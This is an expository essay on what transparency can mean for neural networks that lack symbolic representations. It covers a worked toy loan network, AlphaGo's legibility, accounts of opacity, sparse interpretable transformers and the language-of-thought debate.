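# What Transparency Can Mean for Learned Models Without Symbolic Representations

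## Symbols, distributed representations and the problem they pose for transparency

Transparency, in discussions of artificial intelligence, means that a given person can know what they need to know, for a given purpose, about how a system works. It comes in several kinds, but people who ask for it often picture a list of the rules that the system follows, or of the reasons behind a particular decision. That picture suits a program whose rules a programmer wrote, but less obviously suits a learned model, which is a neural network whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training. Nobody wrote rules into the model, and whatever it gained from training is spread over a great many of those numbers at once. It is unclear whether anybody could extract a list of rules from them.

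### How a neural network computes

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry, on the movement in cognitive science that tries to explain intelligence with such networks, divides the units into input units, which represent features of the case at hand, output units, which give the result, and hidden units in between. To compute a hidden unit's activation, the network multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight on the connection, then adds up the products. It usually then adjusts the total, for example by replacing it with zero when it falls below a certain level. All the units do roughly the same calculation, so what a network can do depends mainly on its weights.

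The weights come from training. In backpropagation, the most widely used way of training on examples with known answers, the weights start at random values. The training procedure feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to bring the two closer. It typically repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. If training succeeds, the network also gives good outputs for cases it was not trained on.

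After training, a network uses the same weights for every input but computes new activations each time. So a question about what the network has learned is about its weights, while a question about why it produced a particular output for a particular person is also about its activations.

### One loan policy in two forms

Suppose a lender knows three things about each applicant: whether they earn at least £30,000 a year, whether they have held the same job for two years, and whether they have missed a repayment in the past year. A symbolic program for the lending policy might be a list of rules that the computer reads from the top, stopping at the first rule that applies.

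1. If the applicant has missed a repayment, refuse.
2. If the applicant earns at least £30,000, approve.
3. If the applicant has held the same job for two years, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Suppose an applicant earns £34,000, has spent six years in one job and missed a repayment in March. Line 1 applies, so the program rejects her application. If she asks why, the lender can point to line 1. He can also tell her from the list that her income and job played no part, and that without the missed repayment she would have got the loan under line 2.

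A network can make the same decisions. The example network has three input units, two hidden units called A and B, and one output unit. Each input is 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the weights are made up.

| Connection from | to A | to B |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £30,000 or more | 2 | 1 |
| Same job for two years | 3 | 2 |
| Missed repayment | −1 | 3 |

The output is twice the activation of A minus the activation of B. If the sum at a hidden unit comes out negative, its activation is zero. The lender approves when the output exceeds 2.5. For the applicant above all three inputs are 1, which gives:

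- A = (2 × 1) + (3 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 4
- B = (1 × 1) + (2 × 1) + (3 × 1) = 6
- Output = (2 × 4) − 6 = 2

Two is less than 2.5, so the lender refuses. Without the missed repayment, A would be 5, B would be 3 and the output would be 7, and she would get the loan. Three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight possible applicants, and the network and the list give the same decision for each.

| Income | Same job | Missed repayment | A | B | Output | Decision |
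|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 1 | 3 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 3 | 2 | 4 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 5 | 3 | 7 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 3 | −3 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 4 | −2 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | 5 | −1 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | 6 | 2 | refuse |

Yet line 1 is hard to find between the inputs and the output. Unit B seems the likeliest place, since it has the largest weight from the missed repayment, but its activation is 3 both for an applicant with a good income, a steady job and a clean record and for one with a missed repayment and neither a good income nor a steady job. Unit A has an activation of 2 in one row where the loan is approved and in another where it is refused. The cases can be separated only by using both activations together. Removing a unit also has a different effect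 from removing a line. If the lender removed line 1 from the list, every applicant with a missed repayment and either a good income or a steady job would get a loan. If he removed unit B from the network instead, those with a steady job would get one, but those with only a good income would still be refused.

This network is small enough to work through by hand, which is more informative than looking at A and B. Multiplying the weights through shows that for seven of the eight applicants, the output equals three points for income plus four for the job minus five for a missed repayment. This formula is a fair summary of the arithmetic, but the network doesn't store it, and no step of the computation looks it up. In a large network, where totals drop to zero at many units in many layers, multiplying through yields no single short formula like this.

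### Symbols and patterns

The two versions of the loan policy use different kinds of representation. A symbolic representation is a discrete internal item that stands for something, stays the same from one context to the next and combines with other items by formal rules. The condition "missed a repayment" in the list is an example. The lender could move it to another line, or join it to a new condition with "and", and it would still stand for the same thing.

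*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the standard description of the alternative. In a local representation, each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, each entity is represented by a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. The loan network's hidden units form a very small distributed representation, while its input units are local, with one for each fact about the applicant.

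A conventional computer memory keeps each item at an address. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that in a distributed memory, a pattern that is not currently active does not exist anywhere. The network can recreate it because the connection strengths are right, but each connection helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to the place where one item is kept. For the same reason, learning one fact affects others. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its weights also alters what it infers from similar patterns. It becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions, whereas somebody would have to add that fact separately to a list.

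According to Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, a symbol is atomic, meaning that the computation handles it as an indivisible unit, and it designates something. In a symbolic system, then, the objects that the machine manipulates also carry the meaning. In what he calls a subsymbolic system, the machine works at a lower level, manipulating individual units and connections that mean nothing on their own, and patterns over them carry the meaning. This distinction doesn't depend on the hardware, so a neural network with one unit per concept counts as symbolic.

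Every symbolic program runs on bits, which also mean nothing individually, but Chalmers argued that bits differ from the units in a distributed pattern. The bits that encode a symbol always act together and have no separate effects, so any other string of bits would serve as well. Each unit in a distributed pattern has its own effects, so exchanging the pattern for "elephant" with the pattern for "dog" stops the network from functioning properly. Chalmers added the stricter condition that a system is truly subsymbolic only if nobody can redescribe it as computing with symbols at a higher level.

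That condition matters because distributed patterns and symbols can coexist. Hinton and colleagues warned against treating distributed representations as a rival to the rule systems of earlier artificial intelligence. They thought it more fruitful to see distributed representations as one way of building such systems out of parallel hardware, though they expected the higher-level description to capture only the coarse features of what the hardware does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers later divided on this point, with some holding that the brain's network implements a symbolic processor and others wanting to drop symbols from the science of the mind altogether.

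### AlphaGo: a readable search and an unreadable evaluation

The lender had two separate systems, whereas AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, combines a readable process with an unreadable one. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains why it needs both. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can follow every continuation to the end. AlphaGo uses learned networks to reduce the search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network forecasts the result from a given position as a single number. The DeepMind team trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, by adjusting the weights to bring its forecasts closer to the actual results.

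The program uses these networks in a tree search. It repeatedly explores a line of moves from the current position, favoring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the policy network rates as probable but the search has seldom tried. It evaluates the position it reaches and uses the result to update the scores of the moves that led there. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

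In *Limits to Legibility*, Jan Kulveit (2022) used AlphaGo to argue that some good reasoning resists being made legible, meaning laid out in steps that a person can read and check. AlphaGo's tree search is legible because it supports a move with a sequence of board positions that a Go player can follow. Silver and colleagues printed one such sequence, the line that the search had visited most in an informal game against the European champion Fan Hui. They reported that Fan Hui, commenting after the game, preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted to the one he had played. The value network, by contrast, outputs a single number, computed from weights that were trained on millions of positions. Kulveit likened this number to a feeling about how promising a position is, and concluded that AlphaGo could present part of its reasoning but not the most important part.

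His two-part division simplifies the program. AlphaGo evaluated a position by averaging the value network's forecast with the result of a rollout, a quick game played from that position to the end with a cruder policy. The value network alone was good enough to beat every other Go program that the team tested, but averaging it with rollouts was stronger. The tree search also depends on the networks more than his division suggests, since the policy network helps to determine which lines the search explores.

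One commenter on *Limits to Legibility* objected that a full search tree is as unreadable as a full list of the network's arithmetic, because both are far too big. The reply was that one can prune a tree to a size a human can read, and that it breaks up into sequences of positions that are each easy to read. By contrast, a small piece of the network's arithmetic is just some multiplications.

Kulveit then imagined a modified AlphaGo that answers the request for reasons anyway. It would use the search to find a few sample lines of play that turn out as the value network predicted, and show only those. A human player might well find them convincing, but the program would have picked them because they agreed with the prediction, and they would give only a superficial idea of where the prediction came from. Lines of play have limits even when they aren't selected this way. Another commenter described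 learning chess from an engine by proposing alternative moves and watching each one lose. The engine can show that one move is better than another, but the person has to work out the concept that explains it.

Research on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, has since made such evaluations less opaque. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reported human chess concepts in the network, but described its results as "far from a complete understanding". In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted further concepts and taught them to four grandmasters using example positions. The grandmasters got better at solving such positions.

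### The argument from missing symbols

The loan network and AlphaGo suggest a general argument that learned models cannot be transparent. This reconstruction of the argument combines steps from separate debates about minds, reasons and machines, and no single author has put it forward in this form.

1. The reason for a decision is a contentful inner state that produced it.
2. Such a state is a separate, sentence-like item.
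3. To make a decision transparent is to disclose such a reason.
4. Learned networks contain no such items.
5. So nobody can make their decisions transparent.

"Contentful" in the first step means that the state is about something. The usual examples are propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". If a human loan officer turned the applicant down because he believed that she had missed a repayment, the first step would locate his reason in that belief.

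The second step adds the claim that such a belief is an item inside the officer, separate from his other beliefs, with parts that correspond roughly to the words in the sentence that reports it. The best-known version of this claim is the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking operates on sentence-like inner symbols. The third step turns the claim into a standard for explanation, which requires anyone explaining the refusal to identify the item that caused it.

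The lender's list meets this standard because line 1 is a separate item, has the form of a sentence and caused the refusal. The fourth step is the claim that a learned network contains nothing like line 1 that could be shown. This claim rests on distributed representation, hidden units like A and B, and memories with no address.

The conclusion would stand even if the lender disclosed every weight and activation in the network to the applicant. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) makes a related point about the networks behind chatbots. One could in principle write out such a model in full as a single enormous mathematical function, but that description would be useless for explaining why the model behaved as it did in a particular context. The five-step argument goes further, because it rules out every other explanation as well. The argument is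 also valid, so anyone who thinks a learned model's decisions can be transparent has to reject at least one of the first four steps.

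## Kinds of transparency, and whether the lack of symbols causes opacity

A network can have some kinds of transparency without others, but the argument from missing symbols treats transparency as a single thing that a system either has or lacks. Suppose, for example, that the lender builds a larger version of the loan network, which takes in 300 facts about each applicant and passes them through two hidden layers of 1,000 units to one output unit. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the network has 1,301,000 weights. The lender publishes all of them, along with the code that runs the network.

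### What people can know about a published network

Many later discussions of opacity start from the definition Humphreys (2009) gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know them all. For Humphreys, which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process and can also depend on the person. For example, a step in a mathematical proof may be relevant to a reader who needs it to be convinced of the theorem, but not to one who finds it trivial.

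Whether the loan network is opaque depends on who is asking and what they want to find out. For an auditor who wants to check one applicant's result by hand, the relevant elements include over a million multiplications, more than anyone could know. An applicant who wants to know whether her missed repayment made the difference needs far less information. The lender can change that input, run the network again and tell her the new decision without inspecting the weights.

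Humphreys traced essential opacity to the limits of human cognition. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objected that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't arise from people's limitations. Missing records might be an example. If nobody recorded the order of a network's training examples, being cleverer wouldn't help an auditor work it out.

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what someone knows about the system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and the data. A person can have any one of these without the other two.

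Publishing the weights and code gives the public some structural transparency, since anyone can trace how numbers pass through the loan network from layer to layer. But Creel argued that functional transparency is still missing, because such a trace doesn't show why a network classified a case correctly or how much each unit contributed. This is easy to overlook because machine learning involves two algorithms. Engineers know the training algorithm, backpropagation, very well, but they don't know the algorithm that training produced and that is used to refuse loans.

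Run transparency requires records that the weights don't contain. If a clerk put another customer's missed repayment on the applicant's file, the weights and code would still look correct, and the lender would need a log of that run to find the mistake. One of Creel's examples is cosmic rays, which can corrupt the data of balloon-borne telescopes by flipping bits in their electronics, an error that reading the program would not reveal.

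Creel also discussed two criteria from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The published network is not simulatable, because working through the calculations for one applicant would take about 450 days at ten seconds per multiplication, eight hours a day. Humphreys had suggested earlier that a computation would become transparent if it could be slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replied that the obstacle is the length of a calculation rather than its speed, because people can inspect a fast calculation after it has finished, but checking a long one may take more than a lifetime.

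The original three-input network is simulatable, since the outputs for all eight applicants fit in a small table. But it isn't decomposable, because nobody has an intuitive explanation of unit A. A list of a million plain lending rules would be decomposable but not simulatable, because each rule is easy to understand but there are far too many to work through. Creel thought that following a single prediction was too weak a test. A program might be easy to follow for one input, such as one that immediately produces an error message, and unreadable everywhere else.

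The philosopher Florian Boge drew a different distinction between how a network learns and what it has learned. He argued that these are separate dimensions of opacity because researchers can investigate either one while ignoring the other. To study how networks learn, one team measured how much information the hidden layers carried about the input and the desired output during training. The data were arbitrary patterns of dots, and it didn't matter what they stood for. To study what a network had learned, a group of particle physicists removed information about a particle's mass from their data and checked whether the network could still pick out the collisions of interest. In one version of the task, it no longer could. In another, it still did somewhat better than chance until they also removed information about the angles at which particles flew off.

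The published weights alone are not enough to answer either of Boge's questions. But the lender could do what the physicists did and remove the information about job history from the data, then measure how much worse the network's decisions became. He would learn something about what the network relies on, even if he had no idea how training had produced it.

### Søgaard's test for the source of opacity

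None of these definitions mentions symbols, but people often blame opacity on the lack of them. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among explainable AI researchers that opacity is a by-product of a system's complexity and its sub-symbolic nature. A system could have one of these without the other, and the computer scientist Anders Søgaard proposed a way to separate them.

He first distinguished two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why its inputs produce its outputs. It is training-opaque when they cannot explain, in general, how the training data produced its weights. A doctor can likewise justify a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray or to earlier cancer patients with matching symptoms.

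Søgaard takes a model that people already accept as transparent, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, the property is sufficient for opacity. Removing a property from an opaque network would be less informative, because the network might stay opaque for other reasons. Søgaard tested five properties, starting from two kinds of model. Small decision trees sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, much like the lender's list. Small Naive Bayes classifiers work out how common each feature is in each class of training examples, then combine those probabilities to classify a new case.

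| Property added | Enough for opaque inference? | Enough for opaque training? |
|---|---|---|
| Size (very many parameters) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values on a continuous scale) | No | No |
| Nonlinearity (outputs that aren't a weighted sum of inputs) | No | No |
| Instrumentality (parameters without a defined meaning) | No | No |
| Incrementality (training on small batches in sequence) | No | Yes, if the order affects the result |

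One argument that size causes opacity is that even a Naive Bayes classifier becomes unreadable when it has millions of parameters. Its parameters are independent, so a person might go through them one by one and pick out the important ones, but Søgaard argued that many problems have no solution in which only a few matter. A reader can follow the explanation that four positive words in a short film review outweigh two negative ones, but as reviews get longer, the lists of words become too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory. The classifier's training remains easy to understand at any size, because each parameter is a simple statistic of the data that anyone can compute.

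Continuity fails the test straight away, since small Naive Bayes classifiers already work with continuous probabilities and people find them transparent. So does nonlinearity, because small decision trees are nonlinear. Søgaard also considered the ReLU, which is the nonlinear step that the loan network uses to replace negative totals with zero. To argue that short sequences of such steps are easy to follow, he gave an example with two:

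1. If x is more than 30, then f = 3x + 4. Otherwise f = x.
2. If f is more than 15, then g = 4f + 3. Otherwise g = x.

When x is 10, neither condition holds and g is 10. When x is 20, f is also 20, which is more than 15, so g is (4 × 20) + 3 = 83. When x is 40, f is (3 × 40) + 4 = 124, and g is (4 × 124) + 3 = 499. In general, g equals x for x up to 15, 4x + 3 for x above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for x above 30. These steps aren't ReLUs, because f jumps from 30 to 94 as x passes 30 and a ReLU's output never jumps, but the same point applies to real ReLUs. A sequence of a thousand steps would be hopeless to follow, and Søgaard attributed that to its size.

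Instrumentality matters most for the argument from missing symbols because it is the property of having inner parts that don't stand for anything in particular. Søgaard compared hidden units to compound quantities in science. Physicists multiply volume by density to get mass, then multiply mass by velocity to get momentum, and the intermediate quantity causes no confusion. A small decision tree with a question about such a compound would still be transparent. When a unit combines too many inputs for anyone to grasp the combination, he again attributed the difficulty to size.

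Incrementality is the only other property that passes, and only for training. A network with two weights is easy to use by hand, but each weight may be the result of thousands of small adjustments, made in a random order that nobody recorded. Some methods of building decision trees also take examples one at a time, but they avoid this problem because they produce the same tree whatever the order. The training history also doesn't affect how readable the finished network is. If one network's random starting weights happened to match exactly the weights that another network reached through training, the two networks would be equally easy or hard to understand.

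Søgaard addressed the objection that networks are opaque because they combine size, instrumentality and incrementality. He answered that some other methods also combine these properties, and that their small versions are perfectly readable. He had found no example in the literature of a small model with opaque inference, but he acknowledged that he had no proof that size is the only source of opacity.

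### What counts as size

Søgaard's definition of inference-opacity is about why a model gives its outputs in general, so it exaggerates the problem of size for somebody who cares about one decision. A balanced decision tree with a million endpoints is far too big to read, but it reaches each decision after about 20 yes-or-no questions. The refused applicant could read her 20 questions and answers in a minute or two. In the published network, almost any of the 1,301,000 weights may have contributed to her refusal. So a lack of symbols doesn't make a small system opaque, but it does remove a convenient way to understand a big system's decision, which is to pick out the few items that mattered.

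The rival view is that hidden units make a network opaque because they have no human meaning. Boge held a version of this view. He thought a network's weights are adjustable numbers without content, so a scientist can use the network to predict something without gaining the concepts needed to understand it. Søgaard's example of mass doesn't fully answer this, since physicists have a word for mass and a theory about it. Units A and B in the three-input network are a fairer test because they have no name and stand for nothing a lender would recognise. An expert can still multiply through the weights and explain every decision in terms of income, job and missed repayments. This supports Søgaard and also counts against the third step of the argument from missing symbols, which accepts only an inner item with the right content as an explanation.

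Multiplying through stops being useful in a large network, and Søgaard would again attribute this to size, but "size" then can't simply mean the number of parameters. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on children's stories. In one, at most eight of the 8,192 hidden units in each of the five layers can be active at once. For 100 randomly chosen units, a separate language model described what made the unit active, then used only that description to predict whether the unit would be active on new text. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 67% for an otherwise identical network without the limit on active units. For a network with an eighth as many hidden units, which predicted text about as well as the sparse one, it was right only 60.5% of the time, so the smaller network's units were harder to describe.

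These results are consistent with Søgaard's claim that making a transparent model large enough makes it opaque, since all these networks are much too big to take in at once. But they suggest that the relevant size is the length of the shortest accurate description a person could follow. That length depends on the concepts people already have. A feature that means "missed a repayment" has a short description because lenders have a phrase for it, while a unit that responds to a dozen unrelated things needs a long one. The rival view is therefore partly right, because a lack of human meaning is one of the things that make a network's description long.

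If length is the problem, a summary is the obvious remedy. Søgaard pointed out that summaries of networks, like summaries of books, involve a trade-off between abstraction and faithfulness. Cutting a one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* to half a page means leaving out more and generalising more, which creates more room for error. He suggested choosing the summary that minimises a weighted sum of its length and its disagreement with the network.

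The three-input loan network has eight weights, while the points formula that summarises it has three numbers and gives the right decision for all eight applicants. "Approve anyone who hasn't missed a repayment" is even shorter, but it is wrong about the applicant who has a clean record but neither a good income nor a steady job. Matching the network's decisions is also a weak form of faithfulness. The lender's list of rules matches the network on every decision, even though no part of the network corresponds to line 1.

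A summary of a large network that is short enough to read may have to leave out a great deal. Søgaard noted that researchers can sometimes remove 95% of a network's weights with only a small loss in performance, but doing that to the published network would still leave about 65,000 weights.

### Networks built to be readable

The alternative is to make the model readable from the start. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice, people should use interpretable models instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. She also disputed the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate. Her argument was strongest for tables of meaningful facts, like the lender's, where a short list of rules or a simple scoring system may do as well as a network. It was less clear what a readable language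 model would look like.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to build interpretable transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. They trained the models on Python code, and after each adjustment of the weights they set all but the largest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each task by itself.

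One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes, which are individual units or the channels they read from and write to, and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either type. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the position where the quoted text has to close. The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues fixed every node outside a circuit at its average activation, but performance dropped sharply when they fixed the nodes inside the circuit instead.

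The researchers also understood a circuit for closing nested lists well enough to predict how it would fail. The circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the full model closed long nested lists wrongly, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is a modest amount of functional transparency in Creel's sense, because the researchers knew the procedure and not just the arithmetic. The quotation-mark unit also weakens the fourth step of the argument from missing symbols. It is an identifiable inner item with a describable role, though not a sentence, and it came from training rather than from a programmer.

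The circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, in training and in use, than ordinary models of similar ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes that limit as a challenge. Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also said that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

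Even in sparse models, most individual weights remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights by setting each to zero and recording where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three-quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most a quarter. On their strictest measure, which required rules to work reliably on new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model, 1.5% in its ordinary counterpart and 0.4% in a second ordinary model. Their headline range of 12 to 31% uses a looser standard. These rules identify when a weight matters, but not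 what it contributes.

Limiting how many units are active, as Korznikov and colleagues did, may require fewer extra resources than removing weights. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", their model gives "eat" a probability of 98%, and 11 units are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 units or fewer were enough, and the median was 12. They estimated that a model with eight active units per layer instead of 64 would need only about 2.3 times as many units in total to predict text equally well. That estimate comes from five-layer models and very simple stories, and the circuits found for these prompts leave out the attention heads.

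The largest of these attempts is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to use them. A layer just before the output expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept directly. By the company's figures, the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with two to 16 times more computing power. That gap therefore reflects both the readable design and the smaller amount of training. In separate comparisons, the team found that the concept layer reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with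 scale.

Steerling-8B is far larger than the sparse models, and a different part of it is readable: its concept layer, which contains about 4% of the parameters and shows which concepts went into a prediction. The model can also indicate which input words mattered, but neither kind of information shows the steps the rest of the network took from those words to those concepts.

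## Accounts of belief and what each would have transparency disclose

The argument from missing symbols begins with two claims about belief: that the reason for a decision is a contentful inner state that produced it, and that such a state is a separate, sentence-like item. Both claims fit the lender's list, but they less clearly fit the human loan officer who turns the applicant down because he believes she missed a repayment. Philosophers disagree about whether his belief is a sentence in his brain, another kind of inner state, or a pattern in what he does, and some deny that beliefs exist. These views differ on what would show that a learned model believes something, and some of them don't require looking inside the model.

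### Sentences in the head

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the language of thought hypothesis its modern form in 1975. On Fodor's account, the officer's belief is an inner sentence that means "she missed a repayment" and is used by his mind as a belief. If he only feared that she had missed one, the same sentence would play a different role in his mind. The sentence needn't be in English. It is a physical structure in his brain and shares parts with his other beliefs about her and about repayments.

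In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn set two conditions for a system of this kind, which they called Classical. First, its complex representations have parts that are also representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Second, its processes respond to that structure. For example, one operation might turn anything of the form "P and Q" into P, whether P is one word or a long clause. Fodor and Pylyshyn took these conditions literally, so the parts of an inner sentence have to correspond to real physical structures that cause the system's behaviour.

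They illustrated the difference with two machines that infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. On the tape, the expression "A and B" literally contains "A", whereas in the network only the label does, and the network would work the same way if somebody swapped or erased the labels. So nobody can show that a network contains sentences by pointing to the sentences researchers have written next to its parts.

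Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence for inner sentences was systematicity, which is the fact that people who can think certain thoughts can also think certain related ones. Their argument has six steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same goes for many other pairs of thoughts.
2. To think something is to have an inner representation of it.
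3. The best explanation of why these abilities go together is that the two representations consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.
4. So thoughts have parts and structure, as sentences do.
5. The nodes in a connectionist network have causal connections but no such structure.
6. So the mind is not a connectionist network, although a network might be the hardware that runs its symbols.

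Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the opening premise by imagining someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic too. They were willing to bet that animals that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can generally learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square.

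If they are right, a transparent system would have to reveal its inner sentences and what it does with them. This might still reveal less than the lender's list does. Fodor and Pylyshyn stressed that a Classical system need not contain explicit rules, because it can follow a rule that is built into how it operates. Its inner sentences might therefore state facts about the applicant but not the lending policy.

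### How a network can be systematic

A network with one node each for John, the girl and loving does have the problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, because switching on all three nodes gives the same result whoever loves whom. But Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, pointed out that their argument, if it worked, would apply to every network, even those that run a symbolic program, and everyone agrees that those networks can represent such differences. He traced the mistake to the assumption that each concept has a fixed place in the network. In a distributed representation, the pattern for John can change with his role in the thought.

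Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, devised one way to do this. Each person and each role gets a pair of numbers. In this made-up example, John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). To put a person in a role, we multiply each of the person's numbers by each of the role's, which gives four products. We then add the two people's products, position by position.

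| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The girl as loved one | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Total: John loves the girl | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| The girl as lover | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| John as loved one | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Total: the girl loves John | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two thoughts now have different patterns, and a simple calculation recovers who loves whom. In the first total, half the sum of units 1 and 2 is 1, and half the sum of units 3 and 4 is 2, so the lover is (1, 2), or John. Half the differences give the person loved, (3, 1), or the girl. Yet no unit stands for John, because every number in the total combines a contribution from his pattern with one from hers.

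Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that parts which someone can merely recover from a pattern are not in it, and so cannot cause anything. Chalmers responded with an experiment in which a network turned active sentences into passive ones. The network worked directly on compressed patterns for whole sentences without first unpacking them into words, so the sentences' structure affected the result even though the patterns did not contain the words as separate items. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a transformer trained on many small invented grammars could combine new words about as systematically as people do.

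In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin later presented the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If their networks cannot explain systematicity, connectionists lack an adequate theory of thought, and if the networks explain it by implementing a language of thought, connectionists lack an alternative to Fodor's theory. The second case would help someone who wants transparency, though, because such a network would contain inner sentences to disclose.

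This creates a problem for the argument from missing symbols. Suppose a language model handles "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" equally well. If systematicity is good evidence of inner sentences, the model probably contains some, and the argument is probably wrong to claim that learned networks have none. If the model can be systematic without inner sentences, systematicity is not a good reason to think that human beliefs are sentences either. Anyone who wants to hold that human beliefs are inner sentences and that learned networks have none needs some other evidence about human beliefs.

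### Evidence from perception and concept learning

In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) offered such evidence and deliberately made little use of systematicity. They listed six properties that tend to occur together in a language of thought. Its representations have separate parts, which keep their identity whatever role they play. The representations can apply a predicate to a subject, as in "John smokes", and can include logical operators such as "not" and "or". The mind can use them automatically for inference, and they can represent abstract categories, such as bottles in general, without specifying a shape or colour.

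Some of the evidence concerns the representations the visual system uses to track objects. People can forget an object's colour but remember which way it was facing, and they sometimes attach a feature of one object to another. These errors would be expected if the representation consisted of separate parts, but surprising if it were like a photograph. Other evidence comes from teaching people invented words such as "wudsy", which might apply to the tallest object that is either blue or green. Computer models with logical operators built in matched the way people learned these words better than models that compared new objects with remembered examples.

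Quilty-Dunn and colleagues did not count Smolensky's method as a language of thought, because the original elements lose their identity when the numbers combine. They claimed only that the hypothesis was the best available for many phenomena, and allowed that the mind may also use images, maps and structures like those in deep neural networks. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, objected that human thinking fits the hypothesis poorly even on separate parts, stable roles and logical operators. Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, accepted that representations have structure but rejected the further claim that thinking is computation on symbols.

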